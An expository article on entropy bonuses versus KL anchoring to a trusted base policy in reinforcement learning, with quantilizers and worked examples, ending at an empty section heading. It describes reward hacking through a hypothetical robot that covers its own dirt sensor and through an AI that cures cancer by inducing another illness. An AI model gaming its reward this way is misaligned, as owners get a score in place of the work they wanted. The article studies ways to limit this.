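# Entropy Bonuses versus Anchoring to a Trusted Base Policy

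## Two penalties and the formula they share

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical score, the reward. Engineers often add a second term to that score. An entropy bonus rewards the agent for keeping its choices random. A KL (Kullback-Leibler) penalty penalizes it for departing from a reference policy, which may be a way of behaving that people already trust. Engineers usually add an entropy bonus for exploration and robustness, and a KL penalty toward a trusted policy to limit the damage if the reward is wrong. The two terms are almost the same mathematically, so distinguishing them takes some care.

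### A reward that is slightly wrong

A hypothetical household robot earns its reward from a dirt sensor. Each minute it can vacuum, mop, wait, or lay a cloth over the sensor, which earn 2, 1, 0 and 3 points respectively. The points are a *proxy reward*, meaning they approximate what the owner wants. They do this well for every action except covering the sensor, which earns 3 points but is worth nothing to the owner.

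A robot that chose among its four actions at random would cover the sensor a quarter of the time. A robot that maximizes its reward covers it every time. This is *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in a way people did not want. It has little to do with bad luck, because an error that overrates an action also moves that action up the ranking, and a maximizer always picks the top action.

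One might prefer an agent that pursues its goal well enough and then stops. AI safety researchers call this *mild optimization*, or soft optimization. GreaterWrong's wiki entry *Mild optimization* gives the example of a machine asked to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops, without going on to fill other planets with pink cars or trying to raise its score by a tiny amount.

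Capping the reward does not achieve this. Suppose the machine gets 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A second pink car earns nothing extra, but a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success still beats one with a 0.999 chance, and the machine can always take one more precaution, such as a spare pink car. Accepting any plan with an expected score of at least 0.95 is better because a modest plan qualifies. But an extreme plan also qualifies, and so does building a second machine that maximizes the expected score.

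Penalizing side effects is a different approach. An agent that minimizes its impact optimizes the impact measure as hard as another agent optimizes its reward, which tends to expose any flaw in the measure. GreaterWrong describes mild optimization as an open problem and offers a partial lead in the quantilizer, an agent that samples from the best fraction of a base distribution.

### The objective and its solution

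A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. Suppose the robot's human operators have had it vacuum 60% of the time, mop 29%, wait 10% and, by accident, cover the sensor 1%. This gives the policy (0.60, 0.29, 0.10, 0.01), which can serve as a *trusted base policy* if the owner believes that it rarely does harm. A *reference policy* is the distribution a penalty measures from, whether or not it is trusted. The die-roller's policy, which gives every action a probability of 0.25, is the *uniform policy*, and it can also be a reference.

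The *entropy* of a policy π measures how spread out it is:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log \pi(a)$$

With natural logarithms, a policy of always vacuuming has entropy 0, the operators' policy has 0.94, and the uniform policy has log 4 ≈ 1.39, the maximum for four actions.

The *KL divergence* measures how far a policy π lies from a reference ρ:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho) = \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\rho(a)}$$

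The divergence from the operators' policy is log(1/0.60) ≈ 0.51 for a policy that always vacuums and log(1/0.01) ≈ 4.61 for one that always covers the sensor. The divergence is zero only where the two policies agree, and it is infinite if the agent gives any probability to an action that has zero probability under the operators' policy.

Both penalties fit one objective, the expected reward minus a multiple b of the divergence:

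$$J(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) - b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)$$

The number b is the *penalty weight*, which much of the literature calls the temperature. The policy that maximizes J is

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\rho(a)\,e^{r(a)/b}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{a'} \rho(a')\,e^{r(a')/b}$$

In words: start from the reference probability, multiply by an exponential of the reward, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one.

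The proof needs no calculus. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, measure how far an arbitrary policy π lies from π\*. The logarithm of π\*(a) is log ρ(a) + r(a)/b − log Z. Putting that into the definition of the divergence gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho) - \frac{1}{b}\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) + \log Z$$

Multiply by b and rearrange, and the objective appears on the left:

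$$J(\pi) = b\log Z - b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π\*. So π\* is the unique best policy.

The solution depends only on the ratio of reward to the penalty weight b, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving b. A value of b therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of the rewards. The table gives the share of minutes in which the robot covers its sensor under each reference policy.

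| Penalty weight b | Uniform reference | Operators' policy as reference |
|---|---|---|
| very large | 25% | 1% |
| 10 | 29% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 64% | 3.6% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 47% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 99.7% |

As b grows without limit, the agent copies the reference and ignores the reward. As b shrinks to zero, it maximizes the reward, and the choice of reference stops mattering unless the reference gives an action exactly zero probability. No reward can make the agent take such an action, and *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, which applies the same objective to the brain, makes this an explicit condition of its model. The operators' policy makes covering the sensor sixty times rarer than vacuuming, but covering it earns one point more. At b ≈ 0.24, that point multiplies the odds by sixty, so the agent is equally likely to do either.

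The formula gives "mild" one exact meaning. Of the two plans for the pink car, with success chances of 0.999 and 0.9999, a maximizer always takes the second. An agent with b = 0.01 and a reference that assigns the plans equal probability takes the second only about 1.09 times as often as the first. But the formula does not provide the stability required in the wiki entry. If the reference gives some probability to building a second, unpenalized machine, and such a machine would score well, the formula raises that probability as it would for any other high-scoring action.

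Real agents act many times in a row, so an action's value includes what it leads to. The solution keeps the same form, but Q(s, a) replaces the immediate reward r(a). Q(s, a) is the total the agent can expect from taking action a in situation s, including later rewards and penalties.

### An entropy bonus is a penalty toward the uniform policy

Let ρ be the uniform policy over n actions, so that ρ(a) = 1/n. Then

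$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{uniform}) = \sum_a \pi(a)\log\big(n\,\pi(a)\big) = \log n - H(\pi)$$

and therefore H(π) = log n − KL(π ‖ uniform). The policy (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) has entropy 0.94 and lies 0.45 from uniform, and the two add up to log 4. Paying an agent b times its entropy is the same as charging it b times its distance from the uniform policy, apart from a constant payment of b log n. Schulman and colleagues use this to treat the entropy bonus as a special case of the KL penalty.

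Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make the same reduction but ask for less: a base policy that is the same in every situation. That is too generous. For a general reference the algebra gives

$$-b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho) = b\,H(\pi) - b\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{1}{\rho(a)}$$

and the last sum is constant only if ρ is uniform.

This line also shows how the two penalties differ. Every KL penalty contains an entropy bonus plus a term that subtracts b log(1/ρ(a)) each time the agent takes action a. The trusted policy affects the agent only through this second term. Under a uniform reference, the amount subtracted is the same for every action, so it cannot steer the agent toward one or away from another. Always vacuuming and always covering the sensor, for example, both have zero entropy and a KL divergence of 1.39 from uniform. Under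 the operators' policy, the amount subtracted is 0.51b for vacuuming and 4.61b for covering the sensor.

The constant b log n has no effect on a single choice. It can matter when the agent controls how long a task lasts, because the agent collects it again at every extra step. *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) presents a corridor task in which the bonus starts at about 0.14 a step and the task deducts 0.05 a step, so the agent gets more reward by wandering than by reaching the exit.

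### Three reference policies

Three choices of ρ are common in practice. One is the uniform policy, which requires no knowledge of the task. Hussing and colleagues call it an anchor because they pull separate training runs toward it so that the runs end up behaving alike. They do not claim that uniform behaviour is safe. Any fixed policy shared by all the runs would serve their purpose, and the uniform policy is available to every run without extra work.

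The agent's own previous policy is another. Here the penalty keeps each update small, so that one batch of misleading experience cannot wreck what the agent has learned. It does not keep the agent near where it began. Suppose that every round of training solves the objective exactly, with the last round's policy as the reference. The first round multiplies the starting probabilities by exp(r(a)/b), the second multiplies by the same factor again, and after k rounds the policy is proportional to

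$$\rho(a)\,e^{k\,r(a)/b}$$

which is the solution for a penalty weight of b/k. A robot that starts from the operators' policy with a cautious b of 10 covers its sensor 1.2% of the time after one round, 47% after forty and 99.7% after a hundred. The penalty sets the speed of the change and leaves the destination alone.

The remaining choice is a fixed policy that people trust, such as the operators' recorded behavior. Because this policy doesn't change, actions that are rare under it stay heavily penalized however long training lasts. Only this choice adds outside knowledge about which actions are harmful, and that knowledge is only as reliable as the record it comes from.

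### Entropy cost and entropy reward

Yu and colleagues complain that most work on entropy overlooks the distinction between an *entropy cost* and an *entropy reward*. An algorithm of this kind alternates between estimating how good each action is, including its future consequences, and adjusting the policy toward the better actions. An entropy cost enters only the policy adjustment. It keeps the policy spread out in the current situation and does not influence the estimates. An entropy reward also enters the estimates. The agent receives entropy as part of its reward at each step, so situations in which it will later be able to act randomly are rated more highly. Soft actor-critic, a popular algorithm for continuous control tasks such as simulated walking, uses both.

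(The names are not standard. Schulman and colleagues write of an "entropy cost added to the returns", which in the terms used here is an entropy reward.)

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) contains an example that illustrates the difference, though it was written for another purpose. Three equally good routes lead from A to B. One separates at the first fork, while the other two share a road until a second fork. An agent with only an entropy cost splits evenly at each fork, so the routes get 50%, 25% and 25%. With an entropy reward, the shared road is worth b log 2 more because it leads to another free choice. The formula then gives two-to-one odds in favor of the shared road at the first fork, whatever the value of b, so each route gets a third.

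The first agent is random about its next turn. The second chooses less evenly at the fork to make its whole journey more random, so it prefers roads that offer further choices, even though the task doesn't include that preference. A KL penalty can be treated in the same two ways. In the version that Schulman and colleagues analyse, the agent is penalised at every step and includes future penalties in its value estimates.

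### Where the formula came from

The formula has roots in at least three lines of work, and none of them set out to guard against a wrong reward.

In *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006), Todorov looked for control problems that a computer could solve quickly. He started with a system that moves randomly between states when left alone. A controller could change the probability of each next state, but the KL divergence between the new probabilities and the old was added to its cost. The best probabilities are proportional to the old ones times an exponential of minus the expected future cost. After a change of variables, the equation for the value of each state becomes linear, which makes it far easier to solve. Todorov's reference is a distribution over next states, while the robot's is over actions, but the solution has the same form.

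Ziebart and colleagues wanted to infer drivers' rewards from GPS records of 25 taxi drivers, covering over 100,000 miles around Pittsburgh. Many rewards are consistent with the same driving, including a reward of zero everywhere. To assume as little as possible beyond the observed totals, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, they chose the distribution over routes that had the highest entropy while matching those totals. On trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, against 72.4% for a model that predicts the quickest route.

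Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, extended the method to worlds where actions have uncertain results. They also proved that, for an observer who knows only the matched totals, the resulting distribution minimizes worst-case prediction error, measured by log-loss. Here entropy represents the observer's ignorance, and the guarantee applies to predicting someone else's behaviour. The tutorial *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) takes the name "maximum entropy reinforcement learning" from this line of work and uses it for agents that act.

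Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, interpret the divergence as effort. An antelope that considered every possible escape route would be eaten before it finished, so they give the decision-maker a prior, which is the choice it would make with no resources for thinking, and penalize departures from that prior. Their resource parameter is 1/b. With unlimited resources the decision-maker maximizes perfectly, and with none it follows the prior unchanged. *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (2021) notes that with a uniform prior the model reduces to the logit rule for choosing among options. The prior in this theory is only the starting point for deliberation and need not be safe or sensible.

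## The case for entropy: exploration and robustness

The household robot covered its sensor far more often under a uniform reference than under its operators' policy, except at very small penalty weights. This suggests that an entropy bonus is a poor defence against reward hacking, but few engineers add one for that purpose. They add it because it helps an agent learn and helps the trained agent cope when its surroundings change. More recent work claims that an entropy bonus can also improve safety by keeping an agent well away from dangers that somebody has already marked.

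### Learning

In many algorithms, an agent tries different actions only because its policy is random. A robot that settles early on mopping, which earns 1 point, may therefore never discover that vacuuming earns 2. An entropy bonus delays this settling by rewarding the policy for staying random.

Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, suspected that this explanation was incomplete, so they built a test that ruled out exploration as a factor. An agent starts in the top left corner of a five-by-five grid. One corner holds a large reward and another a smaller one. The grid is small enough to calculate the exact gradient, which is the direction of change in the policy's parameters that raises the expected reward fastest. An agent that follows the exact gradient doesn't need to learn from experience, so it can't miss the large reward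 because it explored too little. About 25% of randomly chosen initial policies still led to a suboptimal policy. When the experimenters added an entropy bonus and gradually reduced it during training, none of the initial policies led to a suboptimal one.

When a policy almost always heads for the smaller reward, small changes to its parameters barely change the objective, and the policies between it and the better solution score worse. The entropy bonus makes a slightly more random policy score higher than a nearly deterministic one. With the bonus, Ahmed and colleagues found many directions of improvement where there had been none.

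Ahmed and colleagues then tested three simulated bodies that learn to move: Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah. They directly set the standard deviation of the noise around each action during training, and switched the noise off for testing. In Hopper and Walker, the noisier policies ended with 2 to 8 times the reward of policies trained with a standard deviation of 0.1. They could also be trained with larger learning steps, ten times larger at a standard deviation of 1, apparently because the curvature of the objective fluctuated less during training. In HalfCheetah, the noise made little difference to the final reward or the curvature. The models were small, with five training runs per setting, and Ahmed and colleagues warn that the statistics support only broad conclusions. Still, the grid result is hard to explain by exploration, and the HalfCheetah result shows that the benefit depends on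 the task.

The finished agent doesn't have to act randomly, since the experimenters removed the noise before testing. But the case for entropy as an aid to learning assumes that the reward is worth maximizing, because "better" here means more reward. A robot stuck on vacuuming, at 2 points a minute, is also on a plateau, and a method that helps it off leads it to the cloth, at 3 points a minute.

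### Keeping the score when conditions change

Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to produce one way of doing a task, which fails every time if something blocks it. An agent trained with an entropy bonus learns many ways, and some of them can still work. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, trained a robot arm to push a puck to a goal and then put a barrier in the way. The arm often got around the barrier when trained with an entropy bonus, but almost always hit it when trained without one. The paper also proves two theorems about which changes an agent trained with an entropy bonus can withstand.

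The first theorem concerns changes to the reward. Imagine an opponent who sees the agent's policy and then alters the reward to make the agent's score as low as possible. For a single choice among a finite number of actions, the opponent adds an amount u(a) to the reward of each action, and the theorem amounts to

$$\min_{u}\ \sum_a \pi(a)\,\big[r(a)+u(a)\big] = \sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) + b\,H(\pi), \qquad \text{subject to } \sum_a e^{-u(a)/b}\le 1$$

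The right-hand side is the ordinary objective with an entropy bonus. An agent that maximizes it therefore does as well as possible against this opponent. To see why, write q(a) for exp(−u(a)/b). The average amount added is then −b Σ π(a) log q(a). Because a KL divergence is never negative, this average is smallest when q equals π, and its value there is b times the entropy. (Eysenbach and Levine state the theorem with a positive allowance in the constraint. In this one-step case the equality holds only if the allowance is zero, which matches the version in their appendix.)

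The constraint limits how far this protects against a wrong reward. The terms exp(−u(a)/b) are all positive and add up to at most 1, so with two or more actions, each term must be below 1 and every u(a) must be positive. The opponent can therefore only *raise* rewards. The set excludes any reward that is lower than the training reward for some action. It also excludes the training reward itself, which Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge, saying that the method is not robust with respect to that reward.

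With b = 1, the household robot vacuums 24% of the time, mops 9%, waits 3% and covers the sensor 64%. Under the worst reward in the set, each of the four actions is worth 3.44, so the theorem guarantees an average of at least 3.44 points a minute. The owner actually values the actions at 2, 1, 0 and 0, and by that measure the robot averages 0.56. Her valuation lowers the reward for covering the sensor by 3, which makes the corresponding term exp(3/b). That term exceeds 1 however large b is, so no amount of entropy can bring her valuation into the set.

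*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) describes a guarantee against reward increases as unsatisfying and attributes the problem to the constant that separates entropy from a KL penalty toward the uniform policy. Keeping the constant doesn't change the agent's behavior, but it lets the opponent lower some rewards if it raises others, and it reduces the guaranteed score by b log n. The owner's valuation lowers one reward and raises none, so the guarantee still doesn't cover it.

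In principle, a designer could choose a different training reward so that the set covers the right alternatives. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that for any collection of rewards, there is some training reward for which the entropy bonus produces the best worst-case policy. But the proof builds that reward from the logarithm of the best policy, so the designer would already have to know that policy. Eysenbach and Levine also offer an approximate method that needs only the collection of rewards. On ten small problems, each with five actions and five candidate rewards, it reached 91% of the best possible worst-case score, compared with 60% for choosing at random.

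This result is useful to someone who can list the candidates. An owner who suspected the sensor could list her own valuation alongside the sensor's, and the best worst-case policy would then be to vacuum all the time. She is protected because she suspected the sensor, and the entropy bonus is a way to compute how to act on that suspicion.

There is some evidence that entropy helps with a wrong reward even without such a list. In experiments from *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021), soft actor-critic agents trained on a deliberately altered reward and were then tested on the true one. In both a pendulum task and HalfCheetah, agents did better with some entropy than with none, but too much made them do worse. These are only two simulated tasks, and reward errors designed in advance may not resemble the loopholes an agent finds for itself.

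The second theorem of Eysenbach and Levine concerns changes to the *dynamics*, meaning the probabilities of what happens after each action. Their proof treats a change in those probabilities as if it were a change in reward and then applies the first theorem. For a task of T steps with positive rewards, it tells the designer to train on a more pessimistic reward:

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{T}\log r + H(\text{next state}\mid \text{state, action})$$

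The logarithm makes very large rewards less attractive. The entropy term favors situations whose outcomes are already unpredictable, where an opponent has less to exploit. If the agent's pessimistic reward and action entropy total J in the training world, then its original reward and action entropy total at least T·exp(J) in any altered world within the set.

The set contains worlds that are close to the training world. A world is far from the training world if it makes unlikely something that usually happened in training. The opponent can make a few drastic changes or many slight ones, as long as the total distance stays within a limit. This limit is at least T times the policy's average entropy, so the set is larger for more random policies. But the pessimistic reward is hard to calculate without a good model of the world, and Eysenbach and Levine don't know how their set relates to the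 ones engineers normally use in robust control.

The experiments on physical changes are more persuasive than the theorem alone. When the experimenters moved the puck partway through an episode, only the agent with the largest entropy bonus coped with the larger displacements. In another task an arm inserts a peg into a hole, and an optimizer searched for the most damaging place to move the hole. Both agents succeeded almost every time when the hole moved a little. At 1.5 and 2 centimeters only the agent with the entropy bonus did, and beyond that both failed. (A further test, on altered rewards, is less informative. It scored the agents on reward plus entropy, which is nearly what one of them had trained to maximize.)

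The reward stays the same in all the altered worlds of the second theorem, and the distance between worlds depends only on probabilities. The theorem would hold equally for a reward that nobody cares about. The robustness is real, but it preserves the policy's score, even when a high score doesn't reflect what we want. If the household robot learns several ways to lay the cloth over its sensor, moving the furniture won't stop it from covering the sensor.

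### Keeping away from known failures

*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) has a different goal, which is to keep an agent out of a set of *failure states* even when something disturbs its actions, whether or not its score falls. The paper assumes that the designer has specified this set, such as the grid squares that lie over a cliff.

Avoiding failure takes foresight, because an agent can be doomed before it fails. A pendulum that has leaned too far for its motor to pull it back hasn't fallen yet, but it will. A state is *viable* if some policy can avoid failure from there forever, and an action is viable if it leads from one viable state to another. A safe policy takes only viable actions. In a state s with V(s) of them, its entropy can't exceed the entropy of choosing evenly among them:

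$$H\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big) \le \log V(s)$$

This inequality connects entropy to safety. An agent with an entropy reward does better where it has many viable actions, so it tends to avoid places where most actions lead to disaster. An entropy cost alone wouldn't have this effect.

Massiani and colleagues illustrate the effect with a grid in which three squares in the middle of the bottom row are a cliff. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, can move in four directions, and loses a point for each step until it reaches the right-hand column. In the "fenced" version it can't step off the edge, so squares beside the cliff allow only three actions. The highest possible entropy there is log 3 ≈ 1.10, compared with log 4 ≈ 1.39 elsewhere. The agent still keeps its distance from the cliff, even though it can't fall. Two squares away, it is less likely to move toward the edge, which lowers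 its entropy there and makes those squares a little less attractive too.

The penalty weight b controls how far the agent stays from the cliff. We call b the temperature from here on, to distinguish it from a separate penalty for failure introduced later. At low temperatures the agent takes a short route near the edge, and at higher temperatures it takes a longer route further away. An agent that maximizes only entropy may ignore the task. If it starts on the left, it heads for the top left corner, far from both the cliff and the goal.

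Real environments don't have fences, and the designer usually doesn't know which actions are viable. Massiani and colleagues therefore let the agent fall and penalize it for falling. Without entropy, a large enough finite penalty gives exactly the same solution as a fence. With entropy, no finite penalty does, because the exponential formula gives even the worst action some probability. But they prove that for any small probability δ, there is a finite threshold the penalty can exceed to make unviable actions rare. Above it, the best policy gives each unviable action a probability of at most δ whenever the agent is still in a viable state. A high enough penalty also brings the rest of the policy as close as one likes to the best policy with a fence.

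If δ is small enough, the most likely action in every viable state is also viable. An agent that always takes that action, which Massiani and colleagues call the *mode* of the policy, never fails unless something disturbs it. As in the work of Ahmed and colleagues, the agent can learn with randomness and then act without it.

The penalty must increase with the temperature. Suppose the household robot loses 10 points each time it covers its sensor. With a uniform reference, it covers the sensor about once in 12,000 minutes at b = 1, but 13% of the time at b = 10. Massiani and colleagues observe the same effect in their grid, where any fixed penalty eventually becomes too small as the temperature rises. The necessary penalty can also be very large if the failure occurs long after the fatal action, since the agent discounts distant losses.

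Experiments tested the idea on two simulated machines. The first is a pendulum that starts upright and gets more reward the closer it leans to 40 degrees, an angle from which its motor can't recover. Leaning 90 degrees counts as failure. The second is Hopper, which fails when it leaves a healthy upright posture. The agents trained without disturbances. In the tests, each agent took its most likely action, and random noise of up to a given size disturbed that action at every step. The table shows how often the agents avoided failure, averaged over 25 training runs with 100 test episodes each.

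| Temperature | Pendulum, noise up to 1.0 | Pendulum, noise up to 1.6 | Pendulum, noise up to 2.0 | Hopper, no noise | Hopper, noise up to 0.5 | Hopper, noise up to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 0% | 93% | 31% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 92% | 42% | 100% | 54% | 14% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 98% | 63% | 100% | 92% | 42% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 92% | 61% | 89% | 83% | 48% |

The pendulum's control signal ranges from −2 to 2 and Hopper's from −1 to 1, so the largest disturbances are as strong as the agent's strongest actions. The pendulum's improvement is striking given disturbances this strong. It improves because at higher temperatures the pendulum stands closer to upright, giving up some of the reward for leaning.

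Hopper's results vary much more between training runs. Without noise, agents trained at a temperature of 1.0 do slightly worse than those trained at 0.1, and some high-temperature agents learned to stand still, which is safe but fails the task of hopping. The lowest temperature in the comparison is also 0.1, so it doesn't show how an entropy bonus compares with no bonus. Massiani and colleagues have proved that penalties can replace a constraint, but they have only experimental evidence that higher temperatures protect against noise, and they leave a precise theory of that effect to later work.

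Of the three arguments, this one comes closest to a claim about harm. The agent doesn't need to know in advance which actions are viable, because it learns this from the penalty. But it does need a definition of failure, which a person supplied before training in each of these tasks. Entropy then keeps the agent further from the failures that person defined.

The household robot's behavior depends on whether its owner anticipated that it could cover a sensor with the cloth. If she lists a covered sensor as a failure, the robot has three viable actions, and a large enough penalty will keep it to those three nearly all the time. If she doesn't, laying the cloth over the sensor becomes a fourth viable action. The maximum entropy of a policy that avoids the listed failures then rises from log 3 to log 4, so the entropy bonus rewards the robot for staying where it can reach the cloth.

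## The case for anchoring to a trusted policy

An entropy bonus protected the household robot's owner only after she had named the danger, either by listing a covered sensor as a failure or by writing down a second set of rewards. Anchoring to a trusted policy is meant to protect against dangers that nobody has named. People who already do a job rarely cause disasters, even if they can't say which of their habits prevent them, so an agent that stays close to their behavior should rarely cause disasters either. The strength of this protection depends heavily on how closeness is measured. The usual measure, KL divergence, protects only weakly against rare harms, while a stricter measure protects much better.

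### The quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed the quantilizer in a 2016 workshop paper. A quantilizer uses a base distribution over actions, a proxy reward and a fraction q. It ranks the actions by proxy reward and works down from the top until the actions it has collected have a total base probability of q. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

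The base policy is the behavior of the robot's operators, who vacuum 60% of the time, mop 29%, wait 10% and cover the sensor 1%. The proxy reward gives 3 points for covering the sensor, 2 for vacuuming, 1 for mopping and 0 for waiting. With q = 0.5, the robot samples from the highest-scoring half of the base policy's probability, which is made up of 0.01 from covering and 0.49 from vacuuming. Dividing by 0.5 gives a robot that covers its sensor 2% of the time and vacuums 98%. The table shows, for other values of q, the points the robot scores per minute and the points its work is really worth to the owner.

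| q | Covers the sensor | Vacuums | Proxy reward | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 60% | 1.52 | 1.49 |
| 0.61 | 1.6% | 98.4% | 2.02 | 1.97 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 98% | 2.02 | 1.96 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 90% | 2.10 | 1.80 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0% | 3.00 | 0 |

At q = 1, the robot copies its operators. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer, but only over actions the operators sometimes take. For values in between, it does better than the operators by leaving out their less useful actions.

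MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, describes a quantilizer with a human base as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. One of its examples is a system meant to reduce cancer rates, which could succeed by giving people some other terminal illness first. A badly written reward might rank that plan very highly, but humans would almost never carry it out, so a quantilizer is unlikely to choose it.

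Developers can build a quantilizer without listing every possible action. A program that imitates people can propose actions, a second can score them, and the agent can discard proposals until one scores above a threshold estimated from earlier samples. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that a real system has only samples from the base distribution and only approximates the ideal quantilizer, so the guarantee below may not hold exactly.

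### The bound on expected cost

Write ρ for the base distribution and π_q for the quantilizer's policy. Each action ranked above the cutoff gets probability ρ(a)/q. The action at the cutoff gets whatever remains, which is no more than ρ(a)/q, and every action below it gets zero. So for every action

$$\pi_q(a) \le \frac{\rho(a)}{q}$$

Now let c(a) be the harm an action does that the proxy reward leaves out, and suppose only that c(a) is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over the actions gives

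$$\sum_a \pi_q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \rho(a)\,c(a)$$

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of its base distribution, so the limit is ten times for q = 0.1 and a hundred times for q = 0.01. This bound holds for every non-negative measure of harm, so nobody needs to know which actions are harmful or how harmful they are.

So far this is arithmetic, and it is true of any base distribution, including a die-roller's. Trust enters with one more line:

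$$\sum_a \rho(a)\,c(a) \le k \qquad \text{for some small } k$$

Supporting this claim about the operators requires examining what they did. If they worked for 10,000 minutes without a disaster, and the minutes are roughly independent, the owner can be 95% confident that disasters happen in fewer than about 0.03% of minutes. A 0.1-quantilizer then causes them in fewer than about 0.3%. Without such a limit on the operators' disaster rate, the bound guarantees only that the agent is at most a fixed number of times worse than a policy of unknown quality.

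The owner can use k to choose q. Her guaranteed value is the quantilizer's average proxy reward minus k/q. Covering the sensor scores 3 points but is worth nothing to her, and the operators do it 1% of the time, so k is 0.03. The guarantee is then highest at q = 0.61, where it equals 1.97 points a minute. This matches the robot's actual value to her because only the top-ranked action has an error in its reward. If k were 1, the best q would be 0.9, which removes only the waiting.

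She can do all this without suspecting the sensor, as long as she has a rough idea of how much the operators' behavior harms her in ways the reward leaves out.

### An opponent with a budget

One can also derive the quantilizer from a game in which an opponent sees the agent's policy and decides how harmful each action is. The average harm under the base distribution can't exceed k, so the opponent can assign an action a harm of at most k/ρ(a). This limit is low for actions the operators take all the time and high for actions they almost never take. GreaterWrong describes this opponent as able to make an outcome very bad if that outcome would have been very improbable anyway.

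The opponent's best move is to spend its whole budget on the action whose probability the agent has raised by the largest factor. The damage is then

$$k \cdot \max_a \frac{\pi(a)}{\rho(a)}$$

A robot that always covers its sensor is 100 times as likely to do so as the operators are, so the damage is 100k. If the agent ever takes an action that the operators never take, the damage has no limit.

An agent that wants to limit the damage to k/q must give no action more than 1/q times its probability under the base policy. Under that cap, it earns the most proxy reward by giving the action with the highest proxy reward as much probability as allowed, then the next highest, until the probabilities add up to one. The quantilizer does this, so no policy with the same worst case earns more proxy reward, which is the second half of Taylor's result.

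Maximizing favors overrated actions, so the reward errors that matter resemble an opponent's choices, even though they aren't malicious. But planning for an opponent is pessimistic, and this has a drawback. According to GreaterWrong, a quantilizer would probably fall short of very good long-run outcomes if they were improbable to begin with, because the opponent can spoil them as easily as anything else that is rare.

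The cap on the ratio also helps with the second machine, the maximizer that an agent satisfied with any good enough plan may build. MIRI argues that maximizing is not necessarily an effective way to quantilize. If the operators would build a maximizer once in a million tries, a 0.1-quantilizer would build one at most once in 100,000, however well the maximizer would score. The cap doesn't give the agent a reason to avoid building a maximizer, but it keeps the probability nearly as low as it was for the operators, which is some progress on GreaterWrong's stability requirement for mild optimizers.

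Carey uses the same game to warn about simpler ways of combining imitation with reward. Suppose an agent scores each action on reward and on resemblance to the demonstrations, then takes the action with the highest weighted sum. If actions vary continuously, like the angle of a joint, any exact action has probability zero under the base distribution, so the opponent can make the chosen action arbitrarily bad. The resemblance score doesn't prevent this, because the agent still takes the same action every time. The quantilizer's randomness matters here, but only because it comes from the operators' distribution.

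### When to copy and when to maximize

The bound assumes that c(a) is never negative, so the reward may overrate an action but never underrate it. Carey drops that assumption and splits the true value of an action into the explicit reward and an *implicit reward*, the part the designer left out, which can be a harm or a benefit. The demonstrations are adequate if their average implicit reward is at least −k. The idea is that a teacher must properly demonstrate whatever the instructions leave out. Which policy has the best guarantee depends on what the designer could have left out.

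| What the reward may have missed | Policy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Harms of any size, benefits only up to a limit | A quantilizer |
| Benefits of any size, harms only up to a limit | Copying the base or maximizing the reward, whichever guarantees more |
| Harms and benefits of any size | Copying the base |

If no action can be worse than its score by more than c, maximizing guarantees the top score minus c. Copying the base policy guarantees its average score minus k. For the robot with c = 3, maximizing guarantees 0 points and copying guarantees 1.49. A quantilizer with q strictly between 0 and 1 can't guarantee more than the better of these two options.

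The last row is more troubling. Suppose waiting scores nothing but lets the motor cool, a hidden benefit worth 10 points, while covering the sensor does 100 points of hidden harm. The operators wait 10% of the time and cover the sensor 1% of the time, so the benefit and harm cancel and their average implicit reward is zero. A 0.5-quantilizer stops waiting and covers the sensor twice as often, so its average implicit reward is −2. Increasing both hidden amounts can make this loss arbitrarily large, and only an exact copy of the operators is safe from it.

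Quantilizing is the right choice when the reward mostly errs by being too generous, the operators rarely do harm, and they already do something good often enough that selecting their better actions is worth a higher bound on harm. A vacuuming robot plausibly meets these conditions. An agent whose ordinary actions have large, unpredictable effects may not, and MIRI lists this among the quantilizer's known weaknesses.

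### How much harm a KL limit permits

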